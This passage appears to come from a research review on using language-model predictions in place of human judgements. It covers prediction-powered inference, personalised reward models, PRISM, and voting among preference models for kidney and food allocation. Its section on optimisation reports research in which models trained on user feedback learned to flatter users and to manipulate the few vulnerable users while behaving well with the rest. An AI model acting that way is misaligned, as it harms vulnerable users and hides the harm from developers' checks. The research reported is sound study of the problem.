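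To be sure that a model's errors are harmless, a researcher would need the human answers that the model was supposed to replace. Prediction-powered inference, the correction that van Loon and Kanopka examine for experiments, requires only some of them. It subtracts the model's average error on the *n* people asked from its average prediction for a larger number, *N*. If the *n* people are a random sample, the model's average prediction for them will, on average, equal its average prediction for the larger group. The predictions then cancel, leaving the average human answer, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the model is. *Validating language models as study participants* (2025) likewise notes that the combined estimate targets the same quantity as a survey of the human sample alone. Survey statisticians have long used versions of this correction, and *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos,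 Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended it to predictions from any machine-learning system.

A bad model can still make the estimate less precise. If *f* is a prediction and *Y* an answer, the variance of the estimate is:

Var(*f* − *Y*) ÷ *n* + Var(*f*) ÷ *N*

An ordinary survey of the same *n* people has a variance of Var(*Y*) ÷ *n*. Predictions are easy to generate, so *N* can be very large and the second term close to zero. The method is then more precise than the ordinary survey only if the model's errors vary less than the answers do. The twins in Peng and colleagues' studies do not meet this condition. Their predictions had about 0.63 times the spread of the human answers and a correlation with them of about 0.2, which makes Var(*f* − *Y*) equal to (1 + 0.63² − 2 × 0.2 × 0.63) × Var(*Y*), or 1.145 × Var(*Y*). A survey of 1,000 people combined with these twins would be only as precise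 as an ordinary survey of about 873, so the developer would get a better estimate from the 1,000 people's answers alone.

#### Giving the predictions the right weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by letting the data decide how much the predictions should count. Their estimate of an average is:

estimate = average answer of the *n* + *λ* × (average prediction for all *N* − average prediction for the *n*)

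If *λ* is 0, the predictions have no effect, and if *λ* is 1, this is the original method. With an unlimited number of predictions, the variance is:

[Var(*Y*) − 2*λ* Cov(*f*, *Y*) + *λ*² Var(*f*)] ÷ *n*

Cov(*f*, *Y*) is the covariance, which measures how far predictions and answers rise and fall together. The expression is smallest when *λ* = Cov(*f*, *Y*) ÷ Var(*f*). Substituting this value, and writing *ρ* for the correlation between predictions and answers, gives:

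variance = Var(*Y*) × (1 − *ρ*²) ÷ *n*

To be equally precise, an ordinary survey would need *n* ÷ (1 − *ρ*²) people, which is called the effective sample size. For the twins in the example, the best *λ* is about 0.32, so the predictions get roughly a third of the weight the original method would give them. The table applies the formula to 1,000 interviews. Except in the second and fifth rows, the correlations are square roots of Ahn and colleagues' figures. Those figures pool many questions, so the results are only a rough guide to any single question.

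| Source of the predictions | Correlation with answers to a question | What 1,000 interviews are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Kolluri and colleagues' model on new studies | 0.14 | 1,019 |
| Twins in Peng and colleagues' studies | 0.20 | 1,042 |
| GPT-3 on the election survey | 0.33 | 1,121 |
| Ridge regression in Twin-2K-500 | 0.39 | 1,181 |
| A much better twin (hypothetical) | 0.70 | 1,961 |
| A perfect twin at the retest ceiling (hypothetical) | 0.78 | 2,577 |

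At a correlation of 0.2, a developer who wanted the precision of 1,000 interviews would still have to conduct 960. The money saved on 40 interviews would have to cover the cost of the data behind the twins, and Toubia and colleagues paid each participant $37 to provide such data. At a correlation of 0.7, the predictions would nearly double the survey's effective sample size, and the developer would need only 510 interviews. These figures assume unlimited predictions. With 10,000 profiles, a correlation of 0.7 would make 1,000 interviews as precise as about 1,803 without predictions.

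Even with the perfect twin in the last row, the developer still needs the survey, because the formula does not assume the developer knows the twins are perfect. The developer uses the interviews to check the twins for bias, and noise in people's answers limits how precise that check can be. If the developer knew the twins were perfect, averaging enough of their predictions would give the answer without any interviews.

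*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applies this reasoning to planning studies. It treats human answers as the gold standard and a language model's predictions as potentially informative observations. It defines a "PPI correlation" that measures how interchangeable the two are, uses it to derive the effective sample size, and shows how to divide a budget between expensive human participants and cheap predictions. A developer can then decide how much to spend on each, rather than whether twins are good enough to stand in for people. A small pilot survey would provide an estimate of the correlation, and if it were low, the money would be better spent on interviews.

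#### Where the guarantee ends

With the optimal weight, predictions will not reduce precision, provided the human sample is large enough to estimate the weight well. In simulations with 10,000 predictions, Angelopoulos and colleagues found that the weighted method was essentially never worse than an ordinary survey. The estimate is guaranteed to be unbiased only if the sample is drawn at random from the people concerned. If only enthusiasts for AI agree to be interviewed, the method will accurately estimate the views of enthusiasts rather than those of the whole group. The developer would then need a further correction, such as the weighting by census cells used in MRP, which would work only if the recorded characteristics captured what made the enthusiasts different.

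For a small group, 30 interviews combined with twins' predictions would be only about as precise as 59 interviews alone if the predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.7, and as 31 if they correlated at 0.2. The correlation may also be lower within a group than across the whole public, since part of a twin's accuracy comes from predicting differences between groups.

The correction also applies only to averages. Suppose a developer finds that the twins overestimate support for a rule by 11 points. Subtracting 11 points corrects the estimate of public support, but it doesn't show which people the twins wrongly counted as supporters, so an assistant in Ana's home would have no better information about her.

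Most importantly, the correction applies only to the question that people answered. It would be much more useful if a developer could measure a model's errors on old questions and apply the correction to new ones. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* examines a similar idea for A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of something to randomly chosen users and compares their reactions. It reports on thousands of tests from the media site Upworthy, where adjusting a language model's predictions to fit human data recovered the real effect, but only with certain methods. The adjustment relies on conditions that nobody can verify for a new test and that become less plausible the more the new test differs from the old ones.

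A developer can partly avoid this problem by deciding in advance which questions matter. Hullman and colleagues describe a method by Manning and Horton that defines a complete set of scenarios and tests a random sample of them on people. For the worried parent, the set might contain 400 versions of the question, varying the teenager's age, the subject, the parent's reason for asking and the apparent danger. The developer could ask the public 60 randomly chosen versions, use 30 to find the best way of prompting the model, and measure its accuracy on the other 30. Because the versions were chosen at random, that accuracy would be a fair estimate for all 400, even if the model had memorised some of them. The estimate would be an average, so the model could still be badly wrong about one version, and it would not cover situations the developer had left out of the set.

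## Models of individual raters in the training of AI systems

Developers cannot list in advance every question that users will ask, so training language models already relies on predicted preferences. Developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which one each person prefers. They then train a reward model to predict how much people would like any given answer, expressed as a score, and adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes this as the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

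A reward model can score millions of answers that no one has rated, and each score is a prediction used in place of a person's judgement. The prediction is usually not about any particular person. According to *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025), developers typically assume everyone has the same preferences and combine raters' choices by majority vote or a similar rule before training a single model.

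### What an average rater conceals

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the scores of two answers, *a* and *b*, into a probability:

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))

Here *r* is the score and σ is the function that MRP uses to turn sums into probabilities, so a lead of 3 points gives 95 per cent. To model a single rater *u*, a developer replaces the common score with that rater's own:

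P(*u* prefers *a* to *b*) = σ(*r*ᵤ(*a*) − *r*ᵤ(*b*))

Learning a separate scoring function for each person would take far more answers than most people will give. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) and several similar methods therefore build everyone's scores from the same few features:

*r*ᵤ(*a*) = *w*ᵤ₁*φ*₁(*a*) + *w*ᵤ₂*φ*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ᵤₖ*φ*ₖ(*a*)

Each *φ* measures one feature of an answer, and each *w* is the weight the rater gives that feature. The method learns the features from everybody's comparisons, so a new rater needs to supply only enough comparisons to estimate *k* weights. The model is "low-rank" because a few numbers per person generate a whole row of the will matrix.

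Suppose a parent asks the assistant what their teenager has been asking it about contraception. In this invented example, two raters, Ana and Ben, score possible answers by how much they disclose and how much advice they offer. Ana gives disclosure a weight of −1 and Ben gives it +2, while both give advice +1. The table shows their scores for three answers.

| Answer | Disclosure | Advice | Ana's score | Ben's score | Score with average weights |
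|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent everything | 2 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 1 |
| Declines, but suggests how to raise the subject | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Declines and says nothing more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ana would choose the helpful refusal over full disclosure 95 per cent of the time, and Ben would make the opposite choice just as often. Averaging their weights makes the two answers tie, as they would if Ana and Ben were both indifferent. The average keeps their shared preference for advice over none but loses their disagreement.

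*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) points out that if 51 per cent of users prefer one answer and 49 per cent the other, a system that can't tell users apart must either disappoint the 49 per cent every time or vary its answer and disappoint everyone about half the time. Personal models would let Ana's assistant and Ben's assistant behave differently. A developer could not use them to determine which single rule to adopt for all families, but they would at least show that there was a conflict to settle.

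### Juries of predicted raters

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system that kept raters separate, in this case raters of offensive comments on social media. It used an existing dataset of 107,620 comments, each rated by five people from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Raters disagreed on whether a comment was toxic at all about 36 per cent of the time.

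The model predicts each rater's score for a new comment from the comment's text, the rater's demographic groups and the rater's scores on other comments. The operator then specifies the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men. The software draws matching raters from the dataset, predicts their scores and averages them. It does this 100 times and reports the median of the averages.

On new comments, the jury model's predictions differed from individual raters' scores by 0.61 points on average. The average error was 0.81 for a version that was given only the raters' groups, and 0.90 for a standard classifier, which gives one answer for everybody. The classifier was especially inaccurate for Black raters, with an average error of 1.12, compared with 0.65 for the jury model.

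Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed 16 of the juries. Compared with the raters in the original data, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. On average, a jury reversed 13.6 per cent of the standard classifier's decisions, mainly on comments that raters disagreed about more than usual. Some of these reversals may have had nothing to do with who was on the jury, because the jury model was also more accurate than the classifier when both predicted the average score of the same ten people (an error of 0.27 compared with 0.41).

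The system shows whose opinions were chosen to count, which a majority vote over anonymous raters does not. But the people modeled as jurors never saw the comments being judged, did not deliberate, and were not asked to serve. Gordon and colleagues warn that a company could leave out a group that ought to be heard, or use the jury to avoid blame for its own decisions.

### The people behind PRISM

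Much of the later research on AI answers uses PRISM, a dataset collected in late 2023. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants described how they wanted an AI to behave, then held about six conversations each, some about their values or controversial subjects. Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". This produced 68,371 ratings, each linked to a profile of the person who gave it.

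The British and American samples, of about 300 people each, roughly matched the census by age, sex and ethnicity. All the participants were online survey workers who spoke English, and the full sample leans towards White, Western and educated people. They broadly agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful. They rated the importance of an AI reflecting their values at 54 out of 100 on average, with answers spread widely above and below that.

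### What personal models add

A shared reward model corresponds to the item-mean baseline in Ahn and colleagues' tests of digital twins, so the test of a personal model is whether it outperforms the shared one.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, measured this by splitting each rater's weights in two:

*w*ᵤ = *w̄* + *δ*ᵤ

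*w̄* is the part all raters share, and *δ*ᵤ is how much rater *u* differs from it. In the example, *w̄* is +0.5 for disclosure and +1 for advice. Ana's *δ* is −1.5 for disclosure, Ben's is +1.5, and both are zero for advice.

They fitted this model to 200 people in a dataset called Community Alignment, typically with 225 comparisons per person, and tested it on other comparisons by the same people. An existing reward model picked the preferred answer 64 per cent of the time, and the new model did so about 67 per cent of the time. Setting every *δ*ᵤ to zero changed the new model's accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the gain came from what people had in common. The personal weights also brought no reliable improvement on PRISM.

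The results were no better for people outside the training data. The shared weights alone beat the existing reward model by 2.9 points on 60 such people. Adding personal weights learned from five of a person's comparisons made the predictions 1.2 points worse, and even with 50 comparisons they were no better than with the shared weights alone.

This contradicts the much higher accuracy reported for *LoRe* (2025), a low-rank method that Eldagla and colleagues built on. They found that its published code formatted the rejected answers as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, and the preferred answers as ordinary text. The model could therefore identify the preferred answer from the punctuation. When they corrected the formatting, accuracy fell from about 98 per cent to about 59 per cent.

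A failure to find personal preferences could also result from a flaw in the method. To check, Eldagla and colleagues planted an artificial disagreement between two groups in the PRISM data, and accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent. The method can therefore detect a strong, simple disagreement from that many answers. Real differences may be weaker, or may depend on aspects of an answer that the underlying reward model does not represent.

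Barreto and colleagues had more success with a similar model. After 10 comparisons from each of 500 new raters, it predicted about 70 per cent of their preferences, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same 10 examples, did no better than chance. However, these raters were synthetic. Each was a list of likes and dislikes for 13 measurable features, such as an answer's length, so their preferences had exactly the structure built into the model.

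#### More raters or more answers

Barreto and colleagues also worked out how to spend a fixed number of comparisons. With *m* raters who give *n* answers each, the main term in their limit on the error of a model's measured performance is proportional to:

√[(*W* ÷ *n* + *B*) ÷ *m*]

*W* is how much the model's performance varies from answer to answer for the same rater, and *B* is how much it varies between raters. Collecting more answers per rater reduces only the effect of *W*. If *W* is 1 and *B* is 0.25, 1,000 comparisons from 1,000 people give 0.035, while 1,000 comparisons from 20 people give 0.116, more than three times as much. A developer who wants features that suit people outside the dataset should therefore recruit widely. Learning Ana's weights still requires some answers from her.

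Collecting more answers from one person may also improve predictions about them less than expected. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 algorithms on 46 datasets of people's ratings of texts. The algorithms were not significantly more accurate for people who had rated more texts, but they were clearly less accurate for people who tended to disagree with others. These people would benefit most from a personal model, since a shared model already serves the rest fairly well.

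The large gain in jury learning may be partly due to asking people to rate single comments rather than compare two. Some people rate almost every comment as more toxic than others do, and a model can learn this general tendency, the person signal, from a few ratings. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which shifting each rater's predicted scores up or down by a fixed amount greatly improved accuracy. The person signal doesn't help predict which of two answers someone prefers. If Ana scores every answer 2 points lower than Ben does, the 2 points cancel out when the formula subtracts one of her scores from the other. Pairwise models have to predict the person-by-item signal, which digital twins mostly missed.

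#### Written profiles

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) replace the weights with a description in words. A language model reads some of a person's ratings and writes a short "value profile", which a second model uses to predict the person's other ratings. They trained the second model on half of the raters and tested it on the other half.

On four large datasets, covering political opinions, hate speech, toxic chatbot conversations and moral judgements, the profiles kept over 70 per cent of the useful information in the ratings they summarised, measured by how much the profiles and the ratings each improved predictions compared with knowing nothing about the rater. Profiles were more useful than demographic details except for political opinions, where party affiliation was a strong predictor. The results for PRISM were too noisy for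 firm conclusions.

On two of the four datasets, sorting people into eight groups by profile worked about as well as giving each person their own profile. On those datasets, the profiles seem to capture a person's type rather than what distinguishes that person from others of the same type. Still, a written profile has an advantage over numerical weights, because Ana could read hers and correct it.

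What people say they want can be very informative. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), reward models with no information about the user chose the right answer 70 to 75 per cent of the time, compared with 98 to 99 per cent for a model given the user's actual criteria. The benchmark defines the right answer by those criteria, which partly explains the higher figure, but the result suggests that asking people a few direct questions could be more useful than extensive inference about what they want.

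### A test with the original raters

Accuracy on old comparisons does not show whether people would like a personalised system. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 530 PRISM participants, who returned two years later and talked to four versions of an open language model without knowing which was which. One version was the original model, and another received a description of the participant in its instructions. A third was tuned on everybody's PRISM ratings, and the fourth on the same ratings with a learned code for each person.

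| Version | Chosen after the first answer | Rating compared with the original model (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned with a code for each person | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Tuned on everybody's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original model | 22.0% | – |
| Given a description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the benefit came from tuning on a diverse group's ratings. Personal codes added about 1.5 points, a difference that was statistically significant in the ratings but not in the final rankings. Including the description made the results worse, largely because the version that used it gave shorter answers.

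Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant. The simulated participants' overall preferences among the four versions correlated at 0.99 with those of the real participants. But when GPT-4o read a participant's actual conversations, it picked that person's favourite only 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing and 69 per cent for the person's own ratings. It also ranked the two tuned versions in the wrong order, so a developer relying on it would have concluded that personal codes made the model worse.

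Participants also said which methods of personalisation they found acceptable. Methods based on preferences they had deliberately expressed scored 74 out of 100, and methods that inferred preferences from sources such as chat history or demographics scored 53. Participants in Meta's forum had taken the same view, but only about their culture.

### When a system is optimised against the prediction

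A reward model that is right two-thirds of the time, or even 99 per cent of the time, may do more harm in training than one would expect from those figures. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel in an opinion estimate, but training a language model to score highly favours the answers that the reward model overrates, so the errors accumulate in one direction.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a kind of flattery that users dislike but the reward model scores above everything else. The flaw would barely affect the model's accuracy in an ordinary test. But a system that generates 10 answers and gives the user the highest-scoring one will choose the flattery about 1 per cent of the time. With 1,000 answers, it will do so 63 per cent of the time, and with 5,000, over 99 per cent. Training can have a larger effect because it makes the system generate high-scoring answers more often.

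According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the problem arises because the reward model learned from comparisons of ordinary answers, while optimisation produces unusual ones, about which the model has little data. Researchers call the result overoptimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the point where raising the predicted reward lowers the true one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton demonstrated it by optimising against an imperfect reward model and scoring the results with a stronger one. The stronger model's scores could eventually fall, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts.

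Developers limit the damage by penalising a language model for moving too far from its starting point, and by asking people to judge its answers after training. The kind of correction used for survey estimates would also need new judgements after each round of training, because training changes the answers.

Optimisation can also exaggerate preferences that people really have. In PRISM-X, the tuned versions gave longer answers, flattered users more and behaved more like a friend, and participants rewarded all three in conversations lasting a few minutes. Kirk and colleagues worry about the effects over months of use. A parent might prefer an assistant that always agrees with them about their teenager and still be worse off for using it.

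Personal feedback makes these errors harder to detect. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. This would hardly show in average satisfaction. If real users followed the same pattern, a developer who interviewed 100 of them at random would expect to reach two affected users, and would have a 13 per cent chance of reaching none.

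## Models of moral judgement for allocating kidneys and donated food

People's choices between two options can also show how they would share out something scarce. Researchers have fitted models to choices about who should receive a kidney or a food donation, and in some cases have let the models vote. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) calls this voting "virtual democracy". A vote among personal models has to settle the disagreements that a reward model trained on everybody's choices hides.

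### A vote among three models

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) sets out the usual procedure. People choose between pairs of cases, and software fits a model to each person's choices. When a new decision comes up, each model ranks the options, and a voting rule combines the rankings.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe help to run a food charity. A model of each person scores possible recipients by their area's poverty rate, in tens of per cent, and the driving time, in tens of minutes. The weights learned from Ana's choices are +2 for poverty and −1 for driving time. Ben's are +1 and −4, and Chloe's are +1 and −2. With three options, the Borda count, a common voting rule, gives an option 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and 0 for each last place.

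| Recipient | Poverty rate | Drive | Ana's score | Ben's score | Chloe's score | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pantry | 60% | 40 min | 8 | −10 | −2 | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 |
| Shelter | 40% | 20 min | 6 | −4 | 0 | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 |
| School | 10% | 10 min | 1 | −3 | −1 | 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 |

The shelter wins, although only Chloe's model puts it first. None of the three people needs to know that the donation exists.

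Noothigattu and colleagues built such models from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. They used about 18 million choices by 1.3 million people. Each option had 23 features, such as the number of children or whether pedestrians were crossing legally. For each voter, the model is:

P(*x* preferred to *z*) = Φ(*β*₁(*x*₁ − *z*₁) + … + *β*₂₃(*x*₂₃ − *z*₂₃))

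Here *x*₁ and *z*₁ are the two options' values on a feature, and *β*₁ is the weight the voter gives that feature. The function Φ turns the difference in the options' scores into a probability, much as σ does in reward models. If one option leads by 1 point, the voter has an 84 per cent chance of choosing it.

A car about to crash has no time to run 1.3 million models, so Noothigattu and colleagues averaged all the weights into one summary model. They proved that the option it scores highest would also win under the Borda count and most other common voting rules, if those rules were applied to the summary model's own rankings. However, averaging can give a different result from a vote among the separate models. If all of Ana's weights were ten times larger, her ranking and the Borda result would stay the same, but the average weights would favour the pantry. In tests on the Moral Machine data,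 though, the summary model picked the same winner as a Borda count over the modelled voters 98.2 per cent of the time with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten.

These figures show only that the summary matched the models. Noothigattu and colleagues had no real vote on the same dilemmas to test whether the models matched the people. The average visitor had made only about 14 choices, fewer than the 23 weights in the model. In simulations with 20 voters and 10 features, the method identified the group's true winner among five options 84 per cent of the time with 30 choices per voter, and 92 per cent of the time with 100. With 20 features and 30 choices per voter, it did so only 75 per cent of the time.

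One remedy is to use other people's answers when fitting each person's model, as partial pooling does in MRP. Noothigattu and colleagues cite later work that predicted Moral Machine choices better this way. *Proportional Aggregation* instead fits one model per country and treats the countries as voters. It cautions that its results do not show that such models are ready to automate moral reasoning.

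### Models that people built and inspected

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with people who had first-hand knowledge of the decisions. 412 Food Rescue is a charity in Pittsburgh whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers chose the recipients, and each handled more than 100 donations on a busy day. A fifth of the recipients received 70 per cent of the donations, partly because dispatchers tended to remember organisations they had used recently.

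The researchers recruited three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. The people who eat the food did not take part. The models used eight factors identified in earlier interviews, including travel time, poverty rate, the recipient's size and the time since its last donation.

Each participant thought aloud while choosing one recipient from each of 40 to 50 random pairs, and software fitted a linear model to the choices. Participants could then write a rule by hand, giving points to each factor. Thirteen of them then judged another 50 to 100 pairs to update their learned models. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones. While writing a rule, the volunteer decided that size should not matter, and then used the new pairs to test that principle.

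Finally, a researcher showed each participant graphs of both models without revealing which was which. The researcher also went through every test case on which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Of the 15 people who completed this stage, 10 chose the learned model to represent them and 5 chose their handwritten rule.

#### How well the models predicted new choices

Fourteen participants answered 50 new test pairs. On average, the learned models predicted 83 per cent of their answers, and the handwritten rules 78 per cent. Half of the learned models reached at least 90 per cent, but the worst reached only 56 per cent, barely better than guessing.

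It is unclear how much of this accuracy comes from modelling each person individually. All the participants favoured poorer areas and areas with less access to fresh food, and travel time was among the top three factors in every group's average model. A single shared model might therefore have predicted many of the same answers. The new pairs also varied the same eight factors as the training pairs, so the test provides little evidence about accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of case.

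Some participants cared about more than accuracy. The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his handwritten rule, which predicted 76 per cent of his answers, over a learned model that predicted 90 per cent. He thought a policy should follow from principles rather than a series of individual decisions. A staff member's handwritten rule emphasised poverty and income, while her learned model emphasised travel time. She chose the learned model because she thought it was more practical. Since both came from her, the way the researchers asked had influenced which values they found.

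#### Dividing the votes

All but one participant thought some groups should have more votes than others. On average, they gave 46 per cent of the votes to the charity's staff, 24 per cent to recipients, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. The models of the three staff members therefore had about 15 votes each out of 100, and those of the eight recipients had 3 each. For every donation, the models rank all eligible organisations, and a dispatcher sees the top 12 and makes the final choice.

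Participants said that involving several groups made them trust the algorithm and the charity more. Nearly all were glad that a dispatcher made the final decision. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty, income and food access. She also could not tell whether other people had put as much thought into their models as she had.

These participants came closer to authorising their models than anyone in the surveys and digital-twin studies. They knew what the models were for, checked the models' predictions and chose which model would vote. But they were volunteers, and eight of the 23 dropped out before the end, so the favourable reactions may not be typical.

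Lee and colleagues then ran the system on records of 1,760 past donations.

| | Dispatchers' choices | Models' top choices |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, where 0 is perfect equality and 100 means one recipient gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Donations going to the half of recipients that got the fewest | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
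| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Choosing recipients at random would have spread donations even more equally, with a Gini index of 32, so the shift towards poorer areas is better evidence that the votes reflected participants' priorities. Still, a test on old records cannot show whether participants would have approved of each choice.

When the same models vote on one donation after another, a majority with similar weights could win every time. *Proportional Aggregation* tests rules meant to give minorities their share of a series of decisions, and *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) proposes a linear ranking rule for the same purpose. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that AI systems assembled from many contributors' models could hold votes like those in WeBuildAI, but its own systems ran centrally and it did not test such votes.

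### One set of weights for kidney patients

In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, but several sets may tie. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues used public opinion to break such ties.

They first asked 100 people which attributes ought to count, and picked the three most popular: age, behaviour that affects health, and general health. Another 289 people then compared eight fictional patients in all 28 possible pairs. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Freedman and colleagues fitted one score *p* to each type of patient, using another form of the Bradley–Terry formula found in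 reward models:

P(*i* chosen over *j*) = *p*ᵢ ÷ (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)

A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scores 1, and the same patient with skin cancer in remission scores 0.236. The model predicts that a randomly chosen respondent would pick the healthy patient over the other 81 per cent of the time (1 ÷ 1.236). These scores are weights for a whole population, not votes by models of individual people. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) addresses the differences between people that such weights leave out.

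In simulations, the algorithm found a match for about 62 per cent of patients with or without the weights. With the weights, it was nearly twice as likely to match a healthy young patient who rarely drank as a 70-year-old with a history of heavy drinking and cancer. Almost all of the effect was on patients who were hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type. Freedman and colleagues offer this as a proof of concept and do not recommend using their weights in a real exchange, which would need to involve doctors, patients and donors.

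### People who reverse their own answers

A model fitted to someone's choices is useful only if the person would choose similarly next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. Participants answered 60 of these questions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order.

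The larger of two studies had 52 participants. They gave their usual answer more than 99 per cent of the time on three pairs where nearly everybody agreed, and 86 to 88 per cent of the time on three controversial pairs. If a person gives their usual answer to a question 86 per cent of the time, two of their answers to it would match about 76 per cent of the time. Only 5 participants never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

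People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste does not seem to explain the reversals. Reversals were more common when a person's own weights gave the two patients nearly equal scores. This makes it harder to fit a model, because close calls reveal the most about the weights. If Ana prefers a patient who would gain 25 years of life to an otherwise identical one who would gain 5, her choice shows only that she values extra years. Some researchers use active learning, in which software selects the most informative pairs to ask about next. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that how well active learning works depends on the model's assumptions and on how much people's answers vary.

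Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, linear models from two of the same person's sessions made the same prediction for 82.7 per cent of pairs, only a little more often than models of two different people, which did so for 77.7 per cent.

Part of that disagreement comes from fitting a model to only 60 answers. When the researchers generated answers from one fixed rule, models fitted to different sessions agreed only 89.3 per cent of the time. The models used to compare different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions, which made them less noisy, so the true difference between Ana and Ben is probably larger than 5 points. There were also few participants, most of them American, and none had a personal stake in the decisions.

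A person who keeps changing an answer may have no preference between the two patients, but the choice still matters to the patients. For decisions this serious, Boerstler and colleagues recommend asking the same people the same questions on several occasions.

### Reasoning that a linear model cannot express

A person's answers can also be stable but follow a rule that the model cannot represent. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about how they would allocate kidneys. Ten used thresholds or otherwise treated a feature non-linearly. Some simplified hard cases by ignoring features they considered less important. Four changed their opinions during the conversation, and six were unsure of their judgements, sometimes because they wanted more information about the patients. Ordinary people do reason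 in these ways, though 20 interviews are too few to show how common this is.

Suppose Chloe gives a patient 1 point for each year of life they would gain, up to 10 points, because she thinks ten more years is enough for anyone to have a fair chance. She adds 4 points for each child who depends on the patient. A developer shows her four pairs of patients, none of whom would gain more than 10 years.

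| | Patient A | Patient B | Chloe's scores | Chloe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pair 1 | 10 years, no children | 5 years, no children | 10 and 5 | A |
| Training pair 2 | 8 years, no children | 2 years, 1 child | 8 and 6 | A |
| Training pair 3 | 6 years, no children | 4 years, 1 child | 6 and 8 | B |
| Training pair 4 | 10 years, no children | 3 years, 2 children | 10 and 11 | B |
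| **New case** | **25 years, no children** | **12 years, 2 children** | **10 and 18** | **B** |

A linear model with weights of 1 per year and 4 per child fits all four training pairs. In the new case, it gives patient A 25 points and patient B 20, so it wrongly chooses patient A. Any linear model that fits the training pairs would make the same mistake. To fit the second and fourth pairs, a child must count for more than 3.5 years but less than 6. Two children then count for less than 12 years, and patient A would gain 13 more years than patient B, so every such model scores patient A higher. No one could detect this problem from Chloe's four answers, because her 10-year limit didn't affect any of them.

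A more flexible model could represent the limit, but only if the developer collected more answers and asked about patients on both sides of it. Several participants in WeBuildAI favoured medium-sized organisations over both small and large ones, which a linear model cannot represent. When Lee and colleagues added squared terms, the models captured these preferences better but predicted slightly fewer choices correctly overall, probably because they had more weights to estimate from the same number of answers.

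#### Missing features and new considerations

If the training pairs don't include a feature, the model gives it no weight, however much it matters to the person. One of the charity's staff pointed out that a dispatcher might know that an organisation loves peaches and bakes pies with them, which none of the models' eight factors covered. Lee and colleagues had also deliberately left out addresses and types of organisation, because these might have prompted biased assumptions about the people served.

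A new case can also involve a kind of choice that people were never asked about. The respondents in Freedman and colleagues' study chose only between two individual patients, so their answers don't show whether they would save one patient over several. Adding up the patients' scores would favour saving one healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank over four similar patients with skin cancer in remission, because 4 × 0.236 is about 0.94, less than the healthy patient's score. Freedman and colleagues considered it inappropriate to use the scores for such decisions, so their algorithm first maximises the number of transplants and uses the scores only to choose between equally large sets of transplants.

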